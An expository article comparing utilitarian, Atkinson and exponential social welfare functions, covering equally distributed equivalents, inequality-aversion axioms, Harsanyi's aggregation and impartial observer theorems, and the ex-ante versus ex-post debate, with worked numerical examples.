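# Social welfare functions compared: utilitarian, Atkinson and exponential aggregation across people and groups, before and after risk is resolved

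## What does a social welfare function add up?

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the well-being of everyone in a population into a single number or ranking. Governments and the economists who advise them can use it to compare policies that help some people and hurt others. Economists use these functions to study taxation, public health and environmental regulation, and moral philosophers debate the same rules in different terms. The oldest is the utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's well-being. Critics object that this sum doesn't depend on how evenly well-being is distributed.

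Two other families of functions respond to the spread of well-being as well as the total. They are the Atkinson form, named after the British economist Anthony Atkinson, and the exponential form, also known as Kolm-Pollak after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. To choose among these two and the utilitarian form, an evaluator has to decide how much total well-being to give up for equality, and whether to measure inequality by the ratios or the differences between people's well-being. Because few policies have certain results, an evaluator who cares about equality must also decide whether to compare people's chances or their final outcomes.

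### Utility, and comparing it between people

The inputs to a social welfare function are utilities, which are numbers for how well off each person is. The term doesn't imply any particular theory of a good life. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) leaves open whether well-being is pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences, or a list of objective goods such as friendship and accomplishment, since the arithmetic is the same on any of these views. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) takes utility to cover a whole lifetime, including health, length of life, liberty and good relationships. Utility is not the same as income on any of these accounts.

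An outcome is then a list of utilities, such as (9, 1), where the first person has 9 and the second has 1. Writing outcomes this way assumes that a utility of 9 for one person is more than a utility of 1 for another. Economists accept this assumption because of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. As Adler and Sanchirico explain, without comparisons between people, no social ranking can meet a few other plausible conditions all at once.

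How much comparability an evaluator needs depends on the rule. Blackorby and colleagues point out that utilitarians need only compare gains and losses. If one person gains 3 and another loses 2, the total rises by 1, and it still rises by 1 if someone adds 100 to every figure for the second person. An evaluator who gives priority to the worse off must compare levels to know who the worse off are.

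Analysts often have data on groups instead of individuals, so they weight each group by its share of the population. If 20% of people have utility 9 and 80% have utility 1, average utility is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

When results are uncertain, the evaluator ranks prospects. A prospect is a table with a row for each person, a column for each possible state of the world, and a probability for each column. Here a coin toss determines which of two people does well:

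| | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 9 | 1 |
| Second person | 1 | 9 |

Each column is a final outcome. Each row shows one person's chances, which average to an expected utility of 5 for both people. The two people have identical chances but are certain to end up unequal. An ex-ante evaluator averages along each row and then aggregates across people. An ex-post evaluator aggregates down each column and then averages over the states.

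### The equally distributed equivalent

A raw welfare score is hard to interpret because it has no natural unit. Atkinson's 1970 paper on measuring inequality addressed this with the equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the utility level that, if everyone had it, would give the same welfare as the actual distribution.

The mean of (9, 1) is 5. A utilitarian regards 5 each as just as good as 9 and 1, so the utilitarian EDE is 5. Another evaluator might use the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, and get an EDE of 3. That evaluator would accept 3 each in place of 9 and 1, giving up 4 of the 10 units of utility for equality.

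Sheriff and Maguire (2013), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, set out the formulas for all three forms. In the notation used here, with u for utility:

| Form | EDE | Value for (9, 1) | Utilities it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | mean of u | 5 | any |
| Atkinson, ε > 0 | (mean of u^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)), or the geometric mean when ε = 1 | 3 at ε = 1 | positive |
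| Exponential, κ > 0 | −(1/κ) ln(mean of exp(−κu)) | 3.02 at κ = 0.3 | any |

The parameters ε and κ measure the evaluator's aversion to inequality. At zero, both forms reduce to the mean.

The Atkinson EDE is a power mean, calculated by transforming each utility, averaging the results and then reversing the transformation. With ε = 2, the transformation is the reciprocal. The reciprocals of 9 and 1 average 0.556, and the reciprocal of that is 1.8. The exponential form is calculated the same way with a different transformation. At κ = 0.3, the two people's transformed utilities are exp(−2.7) = 0.067 and exp(−0.3) = 0.741. Their mean is 0.404, its natural logarithm is −0.906, and dividing by −0.3 gives 3.02. The result is much closer to 1 than to 9 because the worse-off person's term is eleven times the size of the other.

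For groups, the mean inside each formula is weighted by population. For the society with 20% of people at 9 and 80% at 1, the utilitarian EDE is 2.6, the Atkinson EDE at ε = 1 is 1.55 and the exponential EDE at κ = 0.3 is 1.67.

Some economists skip the last step and work with sums. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2024) writes the Atkinson function as the sum of u^(1−ε)/(1−ε) over everyone (ln u when ε = 1) and the exponential one as the sum of −exp(−κu), with income in place of u. When the population is fixed and outcomes are certain, the sum and the EDE give the same ranking, because undoing the transformation never changes the order. Under risk, an ex-post evaluator who averages EDEs over states may rank prospects differently from one who averages the sums.

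The Atkinson form also needs a utility scale with a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to every utility can change its ranking. At ε = 1 it ranks (4, 4), with an EDE of 4, above (9, 1), with an EDE of 3. Adding 10 to every utility reverses the ranking, since (19, 11) has a geometric mean of about 14.5 and (14, 14) has one of 14. The exponential ranking depends only on differences, so adding 10 doesn't change it, but it needs a meaningful unit. Sheriff and Maguire note that an analyst who converts an outcome from pounds to kilograms has to multiply κ by 2.2, and that leaving κ unchanged can reverse the ranking. The Atkinson form depends on ratios, so it needs no such correction. Economists use these two kinds of invariance to derive each form from axioms.

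When these formulas are applied in environmental work to a harm such as cancer risk, larger numbers are worse. Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, therefore reverse the signs of the parameters, which puts the EDE of an unequal distribution above the mean instead of below it.

### Five principles

Economists compare social welfare functions using axioms, conditions that they think a reasonable ranking should meet. The least controversial is the Pareto principle: if everyone is better off, the situation is better. For example, (10, 2) is better than (9, 1). Adler and Sanchirico use a slightly stronger version, which requires only that someone gains and nobody loses, so (9, 2) is also better than (9, 1). All three forms satisfy both versions. The ex-ante Pareto principle, which applies the same idea to expected utilities, is far more contentious.

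Anonymity means that swapping who holds which position does not change the evaluation: (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good.

Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favors equality, moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their order, so (8, 2) is better than (9, 1). *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) traces the principle to Arthur Pigou's work of 1912 and Hugh Dalton's of 1920. The geometric mean also ranks (8, 2) higher, at 4 against 3. The utilitarian sum is 10 in both cases, so it fails the principle in this strict form.

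Adler and Sanchirico define caring about equality by this principle. In their example, three people start at (100, 200, 300), and a transfer of 50 from the third to the first gives (150, 200, 250), which is an improvement. Their wording also covers a transfer of 150, which gives (250, 200, 150) and so reverses the order of the two people but leaves them closer together. This is the previous outcome with the names exchanged, so given anonymity, covering it adds no new requirement.

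Pigou-Dalton is a weak requirement because it applies only to transfers that keep the total fixed. It does not rank (9, 1) against (3.5, 3.5), since the equal outcome's total is 3 units lower. The geometric mean ranks the equal outcome higher, while the utilitarian sum ranks it lower. In cases like this, the ranking depends on the size of ε or κ.

Under separability, people unaffected by a choice do not influence how the options are ranked. Compare (9, 1, x) with (5, 3, x), where the third person has x in both. The utilitarian prefers the first option and the geometric-mean evaluator the second, whatever x is. Some inequality-averse rules are not separable. Adler and Sanchirico describe one, closely related to the Gini coefficient of inequality, that weights people by rank. With three people, it counts the worst off three times, the middle one twice and the best off once. This rule favours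 the second option if x is 4, by 22 to 20, but the first if x is 100, by 121 to 119. A defender of such a rule would reply that fairness depends on the whole pattern of well-being, including that of the unaffected person. Philosophers who prefer the separable view call it prioritarianism. It holds that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms.

Under risk, statewise dominance requires that one prospect rank at least as high as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. Suppose an evaluator prefers (4, 4) to both (9, 1) and (1, 9), as the geometric-mean evaluator does. Then a policy that delivers (4, 4) for certain must rank at least as high as the coin toss in the table above. Yet each person's expected utility is 5 under the coin toss and only 4 under the certain policy, so the ex-ante and ex-post approaches conflict.

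### Income inequality and utility inequality

Someone can use an Atkinson function of income without objecting to inequality as such. Most people get less out of an extra $1,000 the richer they are, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. A utilitarian who believes this will want to move income from rich to poor because the move raises total utility. Blackorby and colleagues likewise point out that utilitarians can care a good deal about how people share income, even though they do not care how people share a fixed total of utility.

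If utility is u = ln(income), each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. A utilitarian adds up these logarithms, and their sum is the logarithm of the product of incomes. For a fixed population, the product ranks income distributions the same way as the geometric mean, and so does an Atkinson function of income with ε = 1. For example, if two people have incomes of $90,000 and $10,000, their utilities are 11.41 and 9.21. The average is 10.31, which is the utility of $30,000. A utilitarian would therefore accept a fall in total income from $100,000 to $60,000 if the $60,000 were shared equally, despite having no aversion to inequality in utility.

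Such an aversion is a further commitment. Suppose one unit of utility moves from the richer person to the poorer. Their utilities become 10.41 and 10.21, which correspond to incomes of about $33,100 and $27,200. The utilitarian is indifferent between the two distributions because the total is unchanged, but anyone who accepts Pigou-Dalton for utilities prefers the new one.

The exponential form lets us separately measure the effects of diminishing marginal utility and aversion to inequality in utility. Since exp(−κ ln y) equals y^(−κ), the exponential form applied to log income ranks incomes in the same way as an Atkinson function of income with ε = 1 + κ. At κ = 1, incomes of $90,000 and $10,000 are as good as $18,000 each. Diminishing marginal utility lowers the equivalent equal income from the mean of $50,000 to $30,000, and aversion to inequality in utility lowers it further to $18,000.

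An observer who sees only the final ranking of incomes cannot recover that split. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (2008) makes this point about income tax simulations in *Concavity of utility, concavity of welfare, and redistribution of income*. As he describes the convention, readers may take a coefficient of 2 on income to represent a utilitarian whose citizens have sharply diminishing marginal utility, an egalitarian whose citizens are risk-neutral, or a mixture. Researchers can estimate how fast marginal utility falls, for instance from people's behaviour under risk, but aversion to inequality in utility is a value judgment.

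Kaplow derives that the overall aversion to income inequality equals the curvature of individual utility plus η times the aversion to utility inequality, where η is the percentage by which utility rises when income rises by 1%. With log utility and incomes of $10,000 and $100,000, η is about 0.1, so the second term looks small. An extra dollar produces ten times as much utility for the poorer person as for the richer. An evaluator who then applies the Atkinson form with ε = 1 to the utilities values the dollar 12.5 times as highly when it goes to the poorer person, which is only a quarter more than the utility ratio of ten.

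Kaplow warns against relying on that figure, because it depends on the unit of income. When the same incomes are measured in thousands of dollars, their utilities are 2.3 and 4.6, and the ratio rises from 12.5 to 20. In tens of thousands, the poorer person's utility is zero and the ratio can't be calculated. Changing the unit adds a constant to everyone's log utility, which changes the ratio under the Atkinson form but not under the exponential form, where the ratio at κ = 1 is 100 in any unit.

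Kaplow does not conclude that the zero is arbitrary, because it could mark the income below which a life would be too miserable to be worth living. The risks of death that people accept or refuse are some evidence of where that point lies.

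## Why does Harsanyi's theorem lead to adding up utilities?

For more than a century, utilitarians added up well-being without a precise argument for adding. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects, but Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt by Bentham to justify the summing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, add that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare took the summing for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding in the 1950s, both starting from choices under risk. The better known is the aggregation theorem, from his paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

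### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi built on the theory of choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theory covers choices between lotteries, which attach a probability to each possible outcome. Suppose a person can rank any two lotteries, ranks them consistently, and never reverses a preference when the same third lottery is mixed into both options with the same probability (the independence axiom). If the person's preferences also satisfy a continuity condition, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Economists call these numbers von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utilities. If someone is indifferent between $500 for certain and a 70% chance of $1,000, then on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $1,000, the $500 has a vNM utility of 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they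 are on the Celsius scale.

Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms.
- The social ranking of the same lotteries also satisfies them.
- The Pareto principle holds for lotteries. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, they are equally good. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is better.

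It follows that for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where W is society's vNM utility, U₁ to Uₙ are those of the n people, a₁ to aₙ are positive weights and b is a constant. The indifference half of the Pareto principle is enough to get the formula, but it allows weights of any sign. Everyone must also use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and agree on at least one choice, then no social ranking can meet the corresponding premises.

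None of the premises mentions addition, and Harsanyi thought them "almost trivial" as philosophy.

### A proof for two people

Suppose that, starting from an outcome O, it is possible to benefit either Ann or Bob alone. In outcome A only Ann benefits, and in outcome B only Bob does. We can choose the zero and unit of each person's utility scale, so we write the utilities, with Ann's first, as (0, 0) for O, (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. We also set the social utility of O to zero and write a₁ and a₂ for the social utilities of A and B. Both are positive by the Pareto principle, because A and B are each better than O for one person and no worse for the other.

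Now take any other outcome X, say with utilities (3, 2), and compare two lotteries:

| | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| X with probability 1/5, otherwise O | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A with probability 3/5, otherwise B | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Ann and Bob are both indifferent, so the two lotteries are equally good for society. Because society also maximises expected utility, W(X)/5 must equal (3a₁ + 2a₂)/5. Therefore W(X) = 3a₁ + 2a₂, a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

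We can handle a negative utility, as in X = (−1, 2), by mixing X with an outcome that offsets it. An even chance of X or A gives Ann 0 and Bob 1 on average, which is what B gives them for certain. So (W(X) + a₁)/2 = a₂, and W(X) = −a₁ + 2a₂.

The proof needs expected utility both for Ann and Bob, to construct lotteries between which they are indifferent, and for society, to turn that indifference into an equation. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya, 2023) uses the same idea to prove the result for any number of people. It starts from a lottery that gives every outcome the same probability, then shifts a little probability in opposite directions to make two lotteries that give each individual the same expected utility. Society must then be indifferent between them too.

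### Where equal weights come from

The weights a₁ and a₂ depend on the units of utility. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten, we must divide his weight by ten to keep the same social ranking. So we can't infer from the weights how society treats Ann and Bob until we decide how a unit of Ann's utility compares with a unit of Bob's, and the three premises don't supply that comparison.

Once utilities have a common unit, anonymity makes the weights equal. Outcomes A and B now have utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is the other with the names exchanged. Anonymity therefore requires them to be equally good, so a₁ = a₂.

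Harsanyi later proposed choosing everyone's units so that the weights came out equal. Mongin and Pivato object that such units can always be found and that nothing in the theorem justifies choosing them. They prefer his earlier view that each observer brings their own weights. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts their objection. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) distinguish the social aggregation theorem, which yields a weighted sum without comparisons between people, from the utilitarian theorem, which yields an unweighted sum with them.

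The philosopher John Broome thinks the comparisons between people can come from the ethics instead. As Jake Nebel reports his view, we settle how large each person's benefit is partly by judging which benefits it would be better to bring about, and we do this so that the total equals the general good. This builds equal weights into the measure. Nebel disagrees and leans towards an independent way of comparing people. An egalitarian has reason to side with Nebel, because Broome's view guarantees that the sum matches the general good.

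### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's other argument produces equal weights directly. If a poor person recommends a distribution that favours the poor, we can't tell whether the recommendation is impartial. Harsanyi therefore imagined an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's preferences. When imagining life as Ann, the observer ranks lotteries as Ann does, which is called the acceptance principle. If the observer also satisfies the vNM axioms, the value of a policy is the mean of everyone's vNM utilities. For example, an observer facing (9, 1) has an even chance of 9 or 1, which is worth 5.

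The philosopher John Rawls rejected both the equal probabilities and the use of expected utility. He argued that people who didn't know their place in society would choose by maximin, which means picking the option whose worst position is best, so they would take (2, 2) over (9, 1).

Mongin and Pivato describe other difficulties. Alice may be able to imagine having some of Cleopatra's preferences but presumably not all of them, and someone who sets aside all their own preferences may no longer be anyone in particular. Observers' attitudes to risk also differ, as the economist Prasanta Pattanaik pointed out in 1968, so they can reach different rankings. As in the aggregation theorem, the equal weights depend on how each person's utility is scaled, because anyone can rescale a person's utility and change that person's weight to compensate.

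Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, question a different step, in which Harsanyi treats the two kinds of chance his observer faces as interchangeable. Accidents of birth determine who the observer turns out to be, and exist only in the thought experiment. Life chances are the real risks people face once they are born.

Suppose Ann and Bob both want a good that they cannot divide. Whoever gets it has utility 9, and the other has 1. One policy gives the good to Ann, and another decides by coin toss. Harsanyi's observer, who has an even chance of being Ann or Bob, has an even chance of getting the good under either policy and so is indifferent between them. But only the coin toss gives Bob a chance of getting the good. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the aggregation theorem on these grounds.

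Grant and colleagues keep the acceptance principle and assume that each individual satisfies independence for life chances. They require the observer to satisfy it only for accidents of birth. With a technical condition that rules out unanimous preferences between lotteries, these axioms give generalized utilitarianism:

V = z₁φ₁(U₁) + z₂φ₂(U₂) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ).

Here z₁ is the probability of being the first person, U₁ is that person's expected utility, and φ₁ is an increasing function that the observer applies to it. The φ functions are concave exactly when the observer likes life chances at least as much as equivalent accidents of birth. They are linear, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, exactly when the observer is indifferent between the two.

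If φ is the square root for both people, giving the good to Ann is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 5, so it is worth √5, or about 2.24, and the observer prefers it. This is an ex-ante rule because φ applies to expected utilities.

The functions can also differ from person to person, which lets the observer take account of people's attitudes to risk. Suppose the observer is indifferent between being Ann with the good and being Bob with it, and between being Ann without it and being Bob without it. If Ann is more comfortable with risk than Bob, the observer may still prefer to face the coin toss as Ann. An observer who doesn't mind who faces such risks must use the same φ for everyone, though it can still be concave.

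Concern for people's attitudes to risk can work against equality of chances. Grant and colleagues describe a society where everyone hates risk but the observer is almost neutral about it. This observer would like people to know their fates by the time they are born, and so would prefer accidents of birth to life chances.

Harsanyi answered the fairness objection by arguing that the "great lottery" before birth has already given every child an equal chance of being anyone, so a further coin toss adds nothing. It is hard to see why this would satisfy Bob, since the lottery never took place and is only a device for making the observer impartial.

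### Do these utilities measure well-being?

Harsanyi's formula is a sum of vNM utilities, which economists construct from choices between lotteries, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not connected these utilities to well-being.

In the earlier example, $500 has a vNM utility of 0.7, so the first $500 adds 0.7 and the second adds 0.3. This means only that the person would take $500 over an even chance of $1,000. As Mongin and Pivato explain, it doesn't follow that the first $500 does this person more good. If we cube every lottery's expected utility, the cubes rank all lotteries in the same order, but now the first $500 adds 0.34 and the second adds 0.66. The original numbers are special only because we can average them to get the value of a lottery.

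Harsanyi's theorem allows for aversion to inequality in well-being, but only to the degree that individuals are averse to risk in their own well-being. Suppose well-being can be measured independently and everyone's vNM utility is its square root, which makes them risk-averse. If Ann has well-being of 9 and Bob has 1, their vNM utilities are 3 and 1, which sum to 4. If both have well-being of 4, their vNM utilities are 2 each, which also sum to 4. Harsanyi's rule therefore treats the two distributions as equally good. As a function of well-being, the rule is an Atkinson function with ε = 0.5. If vNM utility were the logarithm of well-being, the rule would be the geometric mean, with ε = 1.

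Harsanyi and Sen argued past each other for years about whether vNM utilities measure welfare. Harsanyi said that anyone who accepted his premises would end up maximising a sum of vNM utilities, and that refusing to call them welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen said that he had his own view of people's welfare levels, based on introspection, and no obligation to make it match their vNM utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote him as allowing that one of Harsanyi's theorems was about utilitarianism only "in a rather limited sense", and add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further.

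Greaves tentatively defends Harsanyi by suggesting that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory. She compares it with the size of a cubic package. Everyone can say which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" might mean twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. If well-being was like that, Harsanyi was free to choose the vNM scale and show that utilitarianism is true on it. The dispute with Sen would then be about words. Greaves accepts that if well-being already had some other definite scale, as in the square-root example, the theorem would show weighted utilitarianism to be false.

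Her defence also creates a problem for Harsanyi's opponents. A prioritarian who wants to maximise a sum of concave functions of well-being needs a scale of well-being on which the function is concave. If there is no fact about whether one person's gain is twice another's, there is no fact about how much extra priority the worse off should get.

Mongin and Pivato are less willing to treat the matter as semantic. They think the objection shows only that vNM utilities might not measure well-being. Economists have since proposed extra axioms under which vNM utilities do measure the strength of preferences, and one can judge each proposal on its merits.

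Hosoya takes up one such possibility. In 1936 Franz Alt showed how to construct utilities from comparisons of improvements, such as whether moving from y to x is a bigger improvement for someone than moving from w to z. Charles Harvey later proved a counterpart to Harsanyi's theorem for these utilities. Social value is a weighted sum of Alt utilities if any two improvements that are equal for every individual are also equal for society. Hosoya proves that when both theorems apply to the same society, each person's Alt utility is the same as their utility in Harsanyi's theorem, up to the choice of zero and unit. His proof requires continuous utilities, at least two people who are not indifferent to everything, and enough variety in the possible outcomes.

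For example, suppose Ann's vNM utility is the square root of her money, while her Alt utility is the money itself. Suppose also that a change lowers Bob's vNM utility by 1. In an equally weighted sum of vNM utilities, raising Ann's money from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4 or from 4 to 9 would exactly offset this loss, since each step raises the square root by 1. In Alt utilities, these steps are gains of 1, 3 and 5. The same loss to Bob can't exactly offset all three, so the two sums rank some outcomes differently.

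Hosoya takes his result as a warning about the Pareto principle for lotteries, rather than as a vindication of Harsanyi. When a risk affects only Ann, the principle requires society to evaluate it exactly as she does. Hosoya thinks people should be more careful when acting for society than in their own affairs, but Harsanyi's premises rule this out.

Part of the theorem holds no matter what vNM utilities measure. Mongin and Pivato show that if we replace each person's vNM utility with any other measure that ranks lotteries in the same order, we can still get the social ranking by transforming each person's new utility and adding up the results, so the ranking remains separable.

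### An impossibility result for egalitarians

If vNM utilities measure well-being on a scale common to everyone, then anyone who cares about the distribution of well-being, and not only its total, has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises. Separating the two kinds of utility loosens this constraint only a little. In the square-root example, an evaluator who wanted ε = 1 instead of 0.5 would still have to reject one of them.

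An example due to the economist Roger Myerson shows how the conflict arises. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, present it in this form, with each pair listing Ann's utility and then Bob's:

| | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Opposite fates | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

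Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 1 or 0 in both prospects, so each is indifferent between them. The Pareto principle for lotteries then implies that the prospects are equally good. Someone who objects to unequal final outcomes will prefer the prospect in which Ann and Bob always get the same outcome, and so must reject the principle. Greaves agrees that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject it.

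An evaluator can instead keep the Pareto principle and give up expected utility for society. This suits someone who cares about the distribution of chances, like the generalized utilitarian who wants to toss a coin to decide who gets the good. That evaluator values giving the good to Ann and giving it to Bob equally, but prefers a coin toss to either. An evaluator who maximises expected social utility can't have this preference, because the coin toss has the same expected social utility as giving the good to either person.

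According to Marc Fleurbaey's summary of Harsanyi, which Gustafsson and colleagues quote, weighted utilitarianism under risk is "the only criterion that satisfies the ex-ante Pareto principle" while also being an expected value of social welfare. A utilitarian will take this as a reason to add up utilities, while an egalitarian will take it as a reason to doubt one of the premises. Fleurbaey later weakened Harsanyi's assumptions.

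### Doing without expected utility

An egalitarian might hope that Harsanyi's conclusion depends on the vNM axioms, which many decision theorists reject for individuals. McCarthy and colleagues test this by dropping completeness, continuity and independence, for both individuals and society. Instead, they assume a single ranking of individual chances that applies to everyone, which builds in comparisons between people. They add three conditions for a fixed population. First, two lotteries are equally good if each person has the same chances in both. Second, when everyone has the same chances as everyone else, society ranks lotteries as the individual ranking does. Third, swapping people's positions in one branch of a lottery doesn't change how good the lottery is.

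These conditions are enough to turn any distribution into a gamble for one person. Getting (9, 1) for certain is the same as a coin toss that gives (9, 1) either way. Swapping the two people if the coin lands tails gives a toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9), in which each person has an even chance of 9 or 1. They have the same chances in a toss between (9, 9) and (1, 1), so that toss is equally good. Everyone's chances are identical, and society values them as an individual would value an even chance of 9 or 1. This is the same gamble that the impartial observer faces, but the argument doesn't assume an observer.

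Whether the final ranking looks utilitarian depends on how individuals evaluate gambles. Suppose the individual ranking puts three quarters of the weight on the worse of two equally likely results. An even chance of 9 or 1 is then worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3, so 3 each is socially as good as (9, 1). McCarthy and colleagues prove that, for a fixed population, their conditions are compatible with any ranking of certain outcomes that treats people impartially, including rank-weighted rules that philosophers regard as typically egalitarian. But society must still be indifferent between the shared fate and opposite fates, and between tossing a coin for the good and giving it to Ann.

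If the individual ranking satisfies independence, society again ranks lotteries by expected total utility, though each utility may be a list of numbers instead of a single number where people's gains are hard to compare. McCarthy and colleagues find that a strengthened Pareto principle or a strong separability condition has almost the same effect as independence. So does requiring society to respect stochastic dominance, given some common background assumptions. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one.

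The rank-weighted rule from the previous section shows why dominance is so powerful. It favours (5, 3, 4) over (9, 1, 4), but (9, 1, 100) over (5, 3, 100). Now toss a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First prospect | (5, 3, 4) | (9, 1, 100) |
| Second prospect | (9, 1, 4) | (5, 3, 100) |

The rule ranks the first prospect's outcome higher whichever way the coin lands, so by statewise dominance the first prospect is better overall. But each person has the same chances in both prospects, so if only people's chances matter, the prospects are equally good, which is a contradiction. Gustafsson and colleagues use a general form of this argument to show that the ranking of certain outcomes must be separable.

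Their theorem for a fixed population replaces expected utility with two dominance conditions. Society must respect statewise dominance, and it must favour a prospect that stochastically dominates another for every individual. They also assume at least three people, a complete and continuous ranking of certain outcomes, and a condition called Compensation, which says that some change in one person's utility can always offset everyone else's gains or losses from zero. Society then ranks prospects by the expected value of φ₁(u₁) + φ₂(u₂) + … + φₙ(uₙ), with the same φ for everyone if anonymity holds.

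The adding step is easiest to follow when φ is utility itself and there are only two people. Suppose a fair coin gives them utilities of (9, 1) on heads and (2, 4) on tails. Moving utility between people within each state to get (10, 0) and (0, 6) changes neither state's total, so the prospect is just as good. Swapping the second person's 0 on heads with their 6 on tails leaves that person's chances the same and gives (10, 6) and (0, 0). Moving the second person's 6 on heads to the first person then gives (16, 0) and (0, 0). Each step leaves the prospect just as good, so only the grand total of 16 matters.

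Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this one applies φ to utility in each state before averaging over the states, and φ can be concave. Some inequality-averse versions of the additive ex-post rule therefore satisfy all the axioms. They can violate the Pareto principle for expected utilities, but they never rank a prospect below one that it stochastically dominates for everyone.

However, Compensation is more restrictive than it looks, because the exponential rule fails it while satisfying the other conditions. That rule adds up φ(u) = −exp(−κu), which is always below zero. If two of three people have utility 0, they contribute −2 to the sum, and no utility for the third can raise it above that. At κ = 0.3, the sum for three people with utility 10 each is about −0.15, so no gain to the third person can make the first outcome as good as the second.

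Gustafsson and colleagues remove Compensation in a second theorem by letting the population vary. They must then assume that society can rank outcomes with different numbers of people, and that in at least one case adding a person at some non-negative utility leaves an outcome equally good. They also apply stochastic dominance only to people who are certain to exist, and only when everyone else's situation stays the same. Indifference between the shared fate and opposite fates still follows from the full set of axioms, though not from this weaker condition alone.

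An egalitarian can object to the weaker condition as well. In an example from Gustafsson and colleagues, Ann exists only if a coin lands heads, and then has utility 1. Bob exists either way. He can have 1 on heads and 7 on tails, or 9 on heads and 1 on tails. The second option gives Bob better chances and doesn't affect Ann, so their axiom favours it. But under the first option, everyone who exists is equally well off however the coin lands. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that an egalitarian might accept Bob's worse chances for that reason.

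## Which axioms select the Atkinson form, and which the exponential form?

Harsanyi derived a sum of utilities from choices under risk. We can also derive a sum from rankings of outcomes without risk, but it adds up a transformation of each person's utility, which allows for aversion to inequality. The Atkinson and exponential forms are both sums of this kind. We get the Atkinson form by assuming that the ranking stays the same when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same positive number, and the exponential form by assuming that it stays the same when everyone's utility rises by the same amount.

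### From separability to a sum

Blackorby and colleagues prove a theorem for three or more people. Suppose a complete ranking of utility distributions is separable and satisfies the Pareto principle, in the version where someone gains and nobody loses. Suppose it is also continuous, meaning that tiny changes in utility never make the ranking jump. Then it orders distributions by

g₁(u₁) + g₂(u₂) + … + gₙ(uₙ),

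where every g is an increasing function. If anonymity also holds, we can use the same g for everyone.

We can see where g comes from in how the geometric-mean evaluator compares distributions of utility for Ann, Bob and a third person who always has x. Starting from (1, 1, x), doubling Ann's utility is as good as doubling Bob's. Doubling both gives (2, 2, x), which is as good as (4, 1, x). So raising Ann from 2 to 4 is worth as much as raising her from 1 to 2, and by the same method so is raising her from 4 to 8. Counting these equal steps gives a logarithm, which is this evaluator's g. Separability guarantees that the steps don't depend on x.

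The third person matters because separability adds almost nothing to the Pareto principle when there are only two people. If Bob is unaffected, the Pareto principle already ranks the options by Ann's utility, whatever Bob's utility is. A rule that gives the worse-off of two people twice the weight of the better-off meets every condition, but no choice of g turns it into a sum.

Blackorby and colleagues also argue for separability from a much narrower condition, that the ranking of options shouldn't depend on the utilities of people who are already dead and whose lives are the same under every option. A government choosing a pension policy, for example, shouldn't need to know how well off people were in the Bronze Age. Under the Pareto principle, two histories that give everyone the same lifetime utilities are equally good, even if people live at different times. We can therefore imagine moving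 any unaffected group into the distant past without changing the value of an option, and the condition then applies to them. Someone who rejects separability must either let the utilities of the dead affect the ranking or let dates of birth matter in themselves.

The Pigou-Dalton principle makes g strictly concave, so each extra unit of utility adds less to social welfare than the one before. For example, preferring (8, 2) to (9, 1) requires g(2) − g(1) to be larger than g(9) − g(8), and the principle requires the same for every such transfer.

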